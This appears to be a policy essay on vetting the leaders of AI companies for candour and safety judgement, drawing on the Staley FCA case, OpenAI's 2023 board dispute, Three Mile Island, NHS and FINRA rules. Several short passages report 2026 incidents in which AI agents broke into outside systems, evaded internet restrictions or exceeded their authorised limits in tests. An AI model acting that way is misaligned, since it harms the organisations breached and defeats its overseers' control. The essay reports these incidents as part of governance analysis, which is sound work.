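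Hoyt sent Staley the new draft and asked whether the language was "fair and accurate". When they spoke by telephone the next day, Hoyt said the wording seemed right given what Staley had told him, but that Staley had to decide for himself. Staley said it was fine. The letter Barclays sent on 8 October stated that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before" he joined the bank in 2015.

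The FCA accepted the letter and made no further enquiries. The following month JPMorgan told the FCA about documents that had come to light through American investigations, and the FCA used its legal powers to obtain more than 1,200 emails. In one, from April 2015, Staley thanked Epstein for a flight and a lunch on Epstein's private island and called him "a deep friend". That October he told Epstein how close he was to getting the Barclays job. Their contact continued until about 28 October 2015, the day Barclays announced his appointment. He started work less than five weeks later.

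In its *Decision Notice* (2023), the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in financial services, on the ground that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter. It did not allege that he had taken part in Epstein's crimes or known about them.

### Staley's defence and the ruling

Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which heard the evidence afresh over 12 days. The FCA had to prove that its account was more likely than not to be true. Staley accepted that he had been professionally close to Epstein, but denied that they were personal friends. His main argument was that the letter addressed only whether he or Barclays had known of or been involved in Epstein's crimes, and that nobody had meant it to define the relationship.

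Staley also pointed out that he had not written the letter. He had questioned the phrase about closeness, and the bank's top lawyer had told him the letter would meet the FCA's needs. He said he took "contact" to mean meeting in person, and he had last met Epstein in April 2015. Higgins confirmed that Staley wrote warm emails to many people.

The Tribunal rejected this defence. It found that Staley's emails to Epstein were much warmer than those he sent to other business contacts, and that people can become close through work. The letter said that the two men were not close, which was false whatever the FCA had asked. Higgins and Hoyt believed the statement because Staley, the only person involved who knew the truth, had consistently played down the relationship to them. No evidence supported his claim that Hoyt had told him that "contact" meant meetings.

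The judges concluded that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate and might mislead the FCA. His lawyer had conceded that, if he knew this, it was unreasonable to take the risk. Staley was therefore reckless, and recklessness of this kind is a lack of integrity even without dishonesty. He had also breached the duties of openness and disclosure.

Knowingly approving a false statement is hard to distinguish from lying, but the FCA had alleged only recklessness. That was sensible, because the FCA did not then have to prove that he meant to deceive anyone.

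The Tribunal upheld the ban, finding that the FCA could reasonably impose it. It cut the fine to £1,107,306.92 because Barclays had since cancelled shares that the FCA had counted as part of his pay. Staley did not seek permission to appeal before the deadline, and the ban took effect on 23 July 2025, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). Regulators had already fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter.

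The judges also criticised the FCA because its note of the first call was "clearly inadequate", nobody made a note of the second, and it never set out in writing what it wanted to know. Davidson's request for the phrase about closeness is the best point in Staley's favour, since it is awkward to refuse a regulator that asks for a particular assurance, but Staley only had to tell Hoyt that the sentence was wrong.

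The FCA had asked about Staley's fitness for the job, and it stopped asking because of his answer. A regulator cannot investigate every reply it receives, so it has to be able to rely on what chief executives tell it. This supports the ban, though a critic might call it excessive for two sentences about a friendship. The Upper Tribunal accepted that there was no evidence of Staley acting without integrity at any other time in a long career, and that he seemed to have run Barclays very well.

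### Clearer and harder cases

Some people mislead regulators much more openly. In 2026 the FCA banned Kasim Garipoglu, who owned a financial firm that has since lost its authorisation. The FCA (2026) said he had deliberately obstructed regulators by giving them false and misleading information during an investigation into many years of misconduct. Garipoglu opposed the ban.

In another case, a tribunal found that the director of BriceAmery Capital had repeatedly and untruthfully told the FCA that the firm had never received a complainant's identification documents. According to Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal refuses £1.1m costs claim against FCA in BriceAmery Capital case*, the judge cited the Staley ruling on candour when she refused the firm's claim for costs.

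Courts can disagree about what counts as a lack of integrity. In 2023 the Upper Tribunal decided that the FCA had not shown that Mr Markou, who owned and ran a small financial company, lacked integrity. The Court of Appeal largely overturned that decision (A&O Shearman, *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision*, 2025). Judges disagreed in this case even after a full hearing, so a company's board is unlikely to settle such a question in a few days.

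### What OpenAI's board alleged

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back under a mostly new board.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also alleged that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and had lied to other directors to try to remove her from the board.

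Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events. He had earlier expressed regret at how he handled his dispute with a director. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in an article that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a type of model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary.

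The first two allegations concern omissions, so judging them depends on what a board would reasonably expect to hear. Directors would normally expect to know that the chief executive legally owned a fund bearing the company's name, even if he made no money from it. They had less reason to expect notice of ChatGPT's release if, as Taylor and Summers suggest, nobody thought it was a major product. The other two allegations concern false statements, so a reviewer would need to know what Altman said, what he knew at the time and whether he realised he might mislead the directors.

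The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers did not think a new model needed to go before an internal safety board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not given that advice. If the report is right, Altman's statement was wrong, but he might have lied, repeated something without checking it or misunderstood a conversation. Staley's judges could use the drafts of the letter, the emails and his answers under cross-examination to choose between explanations like these.

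### The review and the lawsuit

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and looked at more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also noted that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

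OpenAI did not publish the detailed findings or the evidence. Someone who accepts everything in the summary still cannot tell from it whether any of the statements at issue were true, and so cannot tell whether Altman misled the board. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought him back. A regulator would have wanted reviewers with no connection to that deal, though the connection does not show that they were biased.

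Some sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company and Altman of betraying its charitable mission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the problems disappear.

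Sutskever also acknowledged that much of his material came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. His testimony is good evidence of what he believed and why the board acted, but weaker evidence of what Altman said to other people, which Sutskever often knew only second-hand. He had also changed sides within days of the dismissal, signing the employees' letter calling for Altman's return.

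The case went to trial in 2026, and Musk lost because the jury found he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest. Even a ruling on the merits would mainly have concerned what OpenAI's founders promised Musk, not what Altman told the board in 2023.

The public evidence does not establish that Altman lied to OpenAI's board, nor does it clear him. He has faced serious accusations, some made under oath, but no neutral body has tested them one by one. A regulator with the FCA's powers could have tested them, though perhaps not quickly. The Upper Tribunal ruled on Staley almost six years after the letter, and he remained in charge of Barclays for nearly two years after the FCA opened its investigation.

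### When AI agents break into other people's systems

The AI incidents of 2026 raise a simpler question of candour, which is how soon the companies told the people affected. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

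Candour concerns what a company does once it knows about a problem, so the weeks before August do not count against OpenAI in the same way as the later delay, though they might show that it monitored its agents poorly. To judge the delay, a reviewer would ask when senior executives heard about the access, what they still needed to find out, and whether anyone decided to wait. Companies often need time to confirm what happened, but the Australian government could have started checking its own systems as soon as it had even an incomplete warning.

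According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. The announcement date does not show that Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI. A fair comparison would need to establish when each company discovered its incidents and told the organisations affected, which may have been before it told the public.

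Laws on reporting incidents would make such comparisons easier. California's law requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. But its definition of such incidents focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover an agent that enters a government portal and hurts nobody. The report also goes to California, so it would not necessarily help officials in Canberra.

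### Would candour work as a test?

Candour is easier to judge than most other qualities in an AI leader because it can often be checked against documents. A reviewer can compare what an executive told a regulator with what his emails show he knew. But these records can be incomplete. In July 2015 Epstein advised Staley to use the telephone instead of email when they discussed the Barclays job, and the FCA's poor notes made its case harder to prove. A regulator of AI companies would do better to put its important questions in writing and require a named executive to sign the answers.

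A candour test also doesn't require agreement on how dangerous AI is. People who expect catastrophe and people who think the fears are absurd can still agree that a chief executive said a safety test had found no problems when he knew it had. This would make a finding against him easier to defend against charges of political bias, though a hostile regulator could still choose whose statements to examine.

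However, the test could punish the companies that disclose most. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes three of them gives a reviewer three sets of decisions to criticise, while one that never looks has nothing to report. Staley had a similar incentive to keep quiet. The Upper Tribunal thought that a full account would probably have led to an investigation and put his job at risk.

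In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as they did not cause an accident or commit a crime. An AI regulator could likewise count prompt disclosure in an executive's favour, and find unfit only those who conceal incidents or avoid learning about them. It would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs, because otherwise executives would still be safest not knowing about incidents.

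The other difficulty is that candour has to be owed to someone. In October 2015 Staley told Epstein that he would "play it simple" with a newspaper and say he knew him only as a client. But the FCA punished Staley for the letter it was sent, because the law made him answerable to the FCA. Altman owed candour to OpenAI's board, which could dismiss him but could not compel evidence from outsiders. The leaders of AI companies also have duties to investors under securities law, and their companies must report some incidents to some governments. But no regulator has a general right to expect them to volunteer what they know about a dangerous model.

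To create a duty of candour for AI executives, legislators would have to decide which facts matter, who must report them and how soon. If the duty is too vague, executives will either send the regulator too many trivial reports or learn only afterwards what it expected. Even under a well-drafted duty, a chief executive could report every danger promptly and still release the model.

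## Can a review assess an AI leader's safety judgement?

Safety judgement is the ability to recognise serious risks from a technology and to act on them even when that means giving something up. An executive can be honest, experienced and open with regulators and still lack it. Safety judgement is harder to assess than integrity or competence, because a reviewer can rarely tell whether a decision was right.

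Suppose Ms Hale runs an AI company, and her safety team asks to delay a new model by a month to investigate a strange test result. She releases it on time and nothing goes wrong. If the chance of disaster was 1%, 99 out of 100 chief executives who made that choice would avoid one and look decisive. If she had waited and the team had found nothing, she would have looked timid, even if waiting was right.

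Reviewers also have no agreed estimate of the risk to judge a leader's views against. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%. A regulator could not fairly call a leader incompetent for agreeing with either group.

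Regulators of nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals know far more about how things go wrong in their industries than AI regulators do about theirs, but they too have struggled to judge the people in charge.

### The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The other, Unit 1, was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to stay shut. The Christian Science Monitor explained that the building was sound, but there were doubts about whether the owner could run a nuclear plant.

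The NRC told its Licensing Board to decide whether the management was competent, but acknowledged that it had no standards for judging this. It gave the Board 13 issues to examine, including maintenance, safety reviews and technical resources. As evidence of misconduct emerged, the inquiry widened to include integrity. In 1984 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, which reviewed the Licensing Board's decisions, called management competence a "slippery concept".

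Some of that misconduct happened during the inquiry. The NRC had ordered the company to retrain and re-examine all its operators, and in April 1981 two shift supervisors cheated extensively in the NRC's exam. A special master, appointed to hear the evidence, found that senior managers had not known about the cheating but were responsible for their staff's negative attitude to the exams. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant at the time of the accident, later pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others in a case about falsified leak tests at the other reactor.

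The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) defines a licensee's character as its candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and "acceptance of responsibility to protect public health and safety". The last is close to safety judgement. The commissioners looked for a pattern of behaviour, including how the company had corrected its mistakes.

In May 1985 the NRC's commissioners voted 4–1 to let Unit 1 restart. By then a sister company, GPU Nuclear, had taken over the plant, and eight of its 12 senior people had joined the group since the accident. The training staff had grown from seven to 55. Three new outside directors, with their own staff, monitored safety and issued public reports. Most of the people who had run or operated the damaged reactor also needed the NRC's approval to hold responsible jobs at Unit 1.

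Commissioner James Asselstine dissented. He thought the majority had missed the pattern by dealing with each failing separately. He also thought the company had improved mainly because its failings threatened to delay the restart. The majority answered that GPU Nuclear had sought independent advice and followed most of it, and that no persuasive evidence implicated its current leaders in wrongdoing.

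Asselstine's objection is hard to answer, since any company will behave well while a regulator keeps its reactor shut. But the majority did not have to rely only on the company's change in attitude, because the new managers and independent safety committee brought in under that pressure could remain after it ended.

The plant's later record is encouraging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1992) put Unit 1 in the top category in six of seven areas, down from all seven in the previous assessment. However, the NRC was rating a plant that it had itself allowed to restart. Unit 1 ran for 34 years after the restart, until 2019, without a serious accident. This is limited evidence of safety, because a plant with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year would have a 71% chance of going that long without one.

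The NRC could also take six years to decide because the reactor was shut down and would still be useful afterwards, whereas an AI model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

### Qualifications for airline managers

US aviation rules require experience, which avoids the problem of judging character. One of them, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (eCFR), lists five full-time posts that an airline must fill with qualified people: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. Anyone else in a position to control flight operations must also have suitable training and experience and understand the safety rules that apply to their work. As worded, this would include a chief executive who interfered in decisions about flights.

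The Federal Aviation Administration sets minimum qualifications for four of the five. For instance, the director of operations at an airline that uses large aircraft needs an airline pilot's licence, three years in command of large aircraft and three years of recent experience managing flight operations. The agency checks managers' résumés and references against the minimums, according to its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*, and can accept comparable experience instead.

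The fifth post is director of safety, for which the same rule requires no particular licence or years of experience. Where minimums exist, they keep out people who don't know the work but are little help in predicting who would ground a profitable flight. They would be even harder to write for AI. A regulator could require a head of safety to have tested frontier models, but few people have done so for long, and the models change so quickly that experience may be out of date within a few years.

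### NHS directors and the Kark Review

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a test that covers past failures of leadership. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, have had to apply it to their directors since 27 November 2014, according to Hempsons' *A review of the Fit and Proper Persons Test*. A director must have the right skills and good character, and must not have been responsible for, or privy to, serious misconduct or mismanagement. The trust decides whether a director meets the test, and the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, checks how the trust decided.

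The barrister Tom Kark told the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into events at a hospital in Chester, that by 2018 many people believed the test was not working. After the board of a community health trust in Liverpool failed badly, a report on the trust recommended a review of the test, and ministers asked Kark to carry it out. Mills & Reeve's *Kark and beyond* reports that the chair of NHS Improvement, another regulator, had meanwhile promised to stop "recycling" senior managers who crossed "a moral line".

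In February 2019, *A Review of the Fit and Proper Person Test* (Kark, 2019) recommended set standards of competence for directors, a central database of their qualifications and history, and compulsory references. NHS England's *Appendix 1* records that the government accepted all three. Kark also proposed a body to deal with serious misconduct, and suggested that it screen individuals' complaints before taking them further and set a time limit for old ones. NHS England later wrote a framework for testing board members, but a director whom one trust considered unfit could still apply to another.

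In July 2025 the UK government announced that it would legislate to let a professional regulator bar senior NHS managers for serious misconduct. A barred manager could not take a senior job at another trust. Serious misconduct would include silencing whistleblowers, which is one of the clearest signs of poor safety judgement. But a manager who listens politely to a warning and then wrongly dismisses it has probably not committed misconduct.

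The older ban on people involved in "mismanagement" is broader and harder to apply fairly. A board fails collectively, but a director who knew about the failure may have objected. The Co-operative Bank's two deputy chairs served on a failing board but voted against its most ambitious deal. A reviewer who looked only at where they had worked would have counted their time on the board against them.

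### Interviews, exercises and forecasts

If a leader's history is ambiguous, a regulator could test the person directly, using a structured interview or an assessment centre. A structured interview puts the same prepared questions to every candidate and scores the answers against a guide. An assessment centre puts candidates through simulated tasks. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) combined decades of research on how well such hiring methods predict job performance.

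| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that a candidate in the top half on the test is in the top half on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Assessment centre | 0.29 | 59% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve; on that measure, a coin toss would get 50%. Clive Adamson's meeting with Paul Flowers at the FSA had no written questions, which made it closer to the weakest method in the table than to the best. A regulator could therefore improve its interviews quite cheaply.

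These figures come mostly from studies of ordinary jobs that used supervisors' ratings to measure performance. Nobody has tested whether an interview can identify a chief executive who would prevent a catastrophe, and there have been too few catastrophes to test this.

Scenario exercises seem closer to real decisions. After the accident, the NRC required Unit 1's operators to train on a simulator that reproduced it, and then to pass an exam on what they had learned. An AI regulator could give Ms Hale a scenario in which a safety test is ambiguous, her head of safety is worried and a competitor is about to launch, and watch whom she consulted and what would change her mind. But instructors know how an operator should respond to a loss of coolant, while nobody knows the right response to Ms Hale's scenario. She could also rehearse, and she would lose nothing by delaying a product that isn't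 real.

Forecasting records have an advantage over both methods because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year of a large tournament and their accuracy in the next, which suggests a good deal of skill. However, the questions were mostly about politics and economics and usually had answers within a year.

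Rare disasters are much less informative. Suppose each of 20 releases has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. One leader correctly says 5% each time and another always says 1%. More than a third of the time, none of the 20 will cause an incident, and the second leader will score better. Predictions about smaller, more frequent events would be more useful, such as how many serious flaws outside testers will find in a model or how soon users will get around its safeguards.

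### What a reviewer could check

A review of an AI leader's safety judgement would have to rely on behaviour that leaves a record. Four indicators seem practical:

| Indicator | What a reviewer could check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping published safety commitments | Each release against the policy then in force, and the reasons for any change to the policy | A leader who promises little has little to break |
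| Acting on internal warnings | What staff reported, who replied and what changed | Some warnings are mistaken, and frightened staff may not give any |
| Giving safety staff power to stop work | Who can halt a release, and whether they have ever done so | The leader may appoint people who will never use the power |
| Accuracy of past risk forecasts | Written predictions made before tests and releases | There may be too few to separate skill from luck |

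It is hard to check whether an AI leader's company has kept its safety promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases like "may consider" about pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether they had broken a promise. Some had weakened their policies without publishing a log of changes.

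Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies did not make clear who had the final say. They scored companies' written policies, and a company might behave better or worse than its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, raises similar concerns about who decides. It recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

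A reviewer could look at how leaders treat staff who raise safety warnings. At Three Mile Island, an engineer working on the clean-up complained that managers were ignoring safety procedures, and the NRC accepted that he had suffered discrimination for it. The NRC treated the discrimination as a single act, partly because the main manager involved no longer had anything to do with Unit 1. A reviewer of an AI company might reasonably take such a case more seriously, since colleagues who see one person punished may keep their own warnings to themselves.

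### Trying the indicators on 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too, and recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

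On a favourable reading, pausing alone would achieve little if less careful companies carried on, and it is more honest to withdraw a promise than to leave it in place with no intention of honouring it. On an unfavourable reading, a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, which is when Anthropic may now continue. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, so dropping the pledge did not rule out stopping. A reviewer would want to know whether Anthropic's safety staff had supported the change, and whether a model in development was about to fail the old test.

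In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

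These decisions were expensive, and no regulator had ordered them. But OpenAI announced both pauses after its agents had got out, and the second incident came less than a month after it restarted its largest run, which might mean that it had restarted too soon. The US Senate was also scrutinising the company by then, so Asselstine's objection applies here too. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of judgement, since OpenAI acted on a test before the public had the model. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

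Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If he gave up revenue to fix a real danger, as he may have, he showed good judgement without being forced to. But he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down, and companies also delay models that don't work well enough. A reviewer couldn't establish the reason for the delay from his public statement alone, but could do so from dated messages between Meta's testers and its executives.

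### Whose opinion of the risk?

A regulator that marked leaders down for any of these choices might be punishing them for disagreeing with it about AI. The Future of Life Institute's index shows how easily this could happen. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute itself had organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. In the index, the institute also criticises the French company Mistral because its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI. A campaigning organisation is entitled to grade companies this way, but a public authority that decided who could run them would need a more neutral standard.

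A review could judge how leaders reach their decisions rather than what they believe about the risk. UK bank regulators already do something similar when they ask whether a senior manager took reasonable steps. A reviewer could ask whether Ms Hale read her safety team's warning, heard from someone who disagreed with her, wrote down her reasons before she knew the outcome and followed her company's published policy. As with candour, people who disagree about the danger could still agree on the answers. A careless decision would also count against her even if, by luck, nothing went wrong.

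Judging the process does not entirely remove the reviewer's opinions, because no chief executive can investigate every worry an employee raises, and somebody has to decide which warnings deserved a response. A company's process can also look better on paper than it is in practice. Asselstine pointed out that Unit 1's operators had cheated in their exams even though the training programme looked adequate.

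A leader who is sincerely optimistic about safety could also follow every step, weigh the evidence and release a model that most experts would have held back. That leader would pass a review of process. Legislators who wanted to prevent the release would do better to set limits on the models themselves, which would apply whatever the leader believed.

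## What would a fit-and-proper test for AI companies look like?

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI companies set limits on their models, and hardly any would vet the people in charge. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar regulator.

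Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models, according to the South African news site TechCentral. The FAA also sets qualifications for airline managers, but Amodei's plan, as reported, covers only models. Under a narrower draft bill that Anthropic has since shared with members of Congress, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

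Two proposals come closer to regulating the people who run AI companies. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should apply to large AI developers as companies, whatever models they are building. One of the duties they list, without endorsing any, is to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. They do not suggest that a regulator should approve that officer, the chief executive or the owners.

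Thomas (2026) goes further in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Under this proposal, each developer would name safety officers, and those who sign off safety evaluations could need a licence from the new body. They could lose the licence if they approved a false result, and could take it with them to another employer. But licensing would not deal with a chief executive who misleads the board about a licensed officer's honest report.

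A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to get government permission to develop advanced models, and some decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee in late 2026. It would make executives more careful, but it would not vet them before they took charge.

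### The part of FINRA that the AI proposals leave out

FINRA screens people for events that disqualify them, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, from working for or controlling a brokerage firm. These "statutory disqualifications" include any felony conviction in the past ten years, a court order against working in the securities business, a ban by a financial regulator, and deliberately misleading a regulator in an application.

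Disqualification is not always final. A firm can ask FINRA to let a disqualified person work there under special supervision, but it must show that this would be in the public interest. FINRA's staff examine the plan and its adjudicators decide. The SEC can review the decision, and a federal appeals court can review the SEC's.

The system is predictable, and it gives disqualified people a way to return. But like the Premier League's old test, it depends on a list of past decisions by courts and other regulators. Financial regulators have produced thousands of such decisions. Nobody has ever banned an executive for mishandling a dangerous AI model, so a similar list for AI companies would catch almost nobody except people with old fraud convictions. A match on the list would be more useful as a reason to begin a closer review.

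### Which companies and which people?

Legislators would first have to define a frontier AI company. Thomas would cover any organisation with a model trained using at least 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current year.

Spending is a better trigger than computing power for a test of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger ones at maths and coding, although it was probably well under the computing threshold. A chief executive also keeps running the company after it retires a model, so retiring one should not exempt the company from the test. Some companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but banking law already has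 ways to treat companies under common control as one. A spending threshold would still miss a small company with a dangerous model.

The test could then treat people according to their power:

| Person | Check |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, board chair, head of safety, and anyone else who can order a release or overrule a decision to stop one | Approval before starting |
| Anyone who can choose most of the directors, or who holds 10% or more of the votes, alone or together with others | Approval before gaining that power |
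| Other directors | Notification, with 30 days for the regulator to object |
| Investors with no say in how the company is run | A signed statement that they will stay passive |

At Anthropic, this would cover both the trustees and the founders, however few shares they own.

The law would also have to cover the people already in charge. If it applied only to new appointments and purchases, today's founders might never face the test, just as Berlusconi's old stake in Banca Mediolanum escaped the ECB. The law could give existing leaders a year to apply and let them stay in their posts while the regulator reviewed them.

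### Criteria and evidence

The regulator could assess a leader's honesty, competence for the job, candour towards boards and authorities, and response to past safety warnings. The law should state what the regulator may not consider, including a leader's politics, criticism of the government and opinion of how dangerous AI is. Otherwise a hostile official could present a disagreement with a leader as doubt about the leader's judgement.

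Applicants would give signed answers to written questions. The Wynn case suggests that one should cover settlements with employees. For AI, the most useful question would be when and why the applicant had overruled a recommendation to delay or stop a model. Investigators could check the answers against documents and confidential interviews with current and former safety staff.

Companies could help by keeping better records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI company name a person responsible for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether it could still be reversed. An outside supervisor would see the whole record and the public would see a summary. The paper also proposes that reviews judge the decision and not its outcome. It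 does not propose using these records to vet anyone, but a fit-and-proper reviewer would learn far more from them than from an employer's reference.

### Who decides, and on what proof?

As in UK banking, a new appointee should have to satisfy the regulator that they are fit and proper, but the regulator should have to prove that someone already in post is not. It could impose temporary conditions if misconduct was more likely than not, but should need clear and convincing evidence to remove a founder permanently.

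Thomas's self-regulatory body is a poor choice for these decisions. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants a similar majority of independents. That may work for writing technical rules, where the companies' expertise is useful. But in a case about a founder, the industry's governors would be judging a competitor. Under Thomas's plan, they would also have to approve the independent governors, so the companies could block anyone they expected to be strict. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues more generally that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

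A government agency could investigate new leaders and approve or reject them, and ask a federal judge to remove anyone already in charge. The SEC has to go to court for some of its bans on company directors, and Anthropic's draft bill would give judges a similar role in decisions about models. Judges are slower than agencies and know less about AI, but the president cannot dismiss them.

A rejected newcomer should see the evidence, receive reasons and be able to appeal to a judge who would hear the case afresh. The agency could have 90 days to decide. If it missed the deadline, a newcomer could start work provisionally, so that officials could not keep somebody out by doing nothing.

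Approval would last three years, with a shorter review at each renewal. Leaders would have to report significant new facts, such as a criminal investigation, within 30 days. Resigning would not end a case that had already begun, which would prevent a dispute over jurisdiction like the one Nevada had with Steve Wynn.

The mildest remedies would be training or a requirement that safety staff report directly to the board. In more serious cases, the regulator could require a monitor or an independent chair, bar the leader from taking part in release decisions, or remove them. It could also require controlling shareholders to put their shares in a voting trust, where an independent trustee votes the shares while the owner keeps the dividends and any sale proceeds. The US government already accepts such trusts when a foreign owner controls a company that does classified work.

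### A founder who misled his board

Suppose Tarnbrook, an invented company, spends $3 billion a year on AI. Its founder and chief executive, Mr Pell, owns 11% of the shares but has 55% of the votes, because each of his shares carries ten.

Tarnbrook's safety team runs 40 trials to see whether a new model will help someone break into a power company's network. The model helps in nine, and Tarnbrook's published policy allows a release only if it helps in two or fewer. The head of the team emails Pell the result on Monday. On Wednesday Pell tells the board that the model has passed its safety tests, and the directors approve the release. Nobody has been hurt by the time she reports him to the regulator six weeks later.

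A list like FINRA's would not help, because Pell has no convictions or bans. A licence for safety officers would apply to the head of the team, who told the truth. Hassabis's standards body might have caught the model if its own tests were similar, but Pell would still have kept his job.

Under this test, the regulator would first make sure the board knew the result. It would need separate powers to deal with the model, since a case against Pell could take months and the model would stay on sale in the meantime. It could also ask a judge to put Pell's votes in a temporary trust, because otherwise he could replace any director who co-operated.

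Pell says an engineer told him the test was faulty, and he expected a second run to clear the model. The regulator has to establish what Pell knew on Wednesday and what he told the board, but it does not have to decide how dangerous the model was. If the engineer did warn him, Pell had a reason to doubt the result, but he should have told the directors about both the result and his doubt, rather than telling them the model had passed when he knew it had not.

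The right decision about Pell depends on the rest of the evidence. He could reasonably stay as chief executive, under conditions, if the engineer's message exists, he ordered the second run at once, and he has no history of misleading people. The safety team would have to report directly to the board, and a monitor chosen by the regulator would check that it did. Because Pell has 55% of the votes and could elect more obedient directors, a trustee would cast his votes in board elections for two years.

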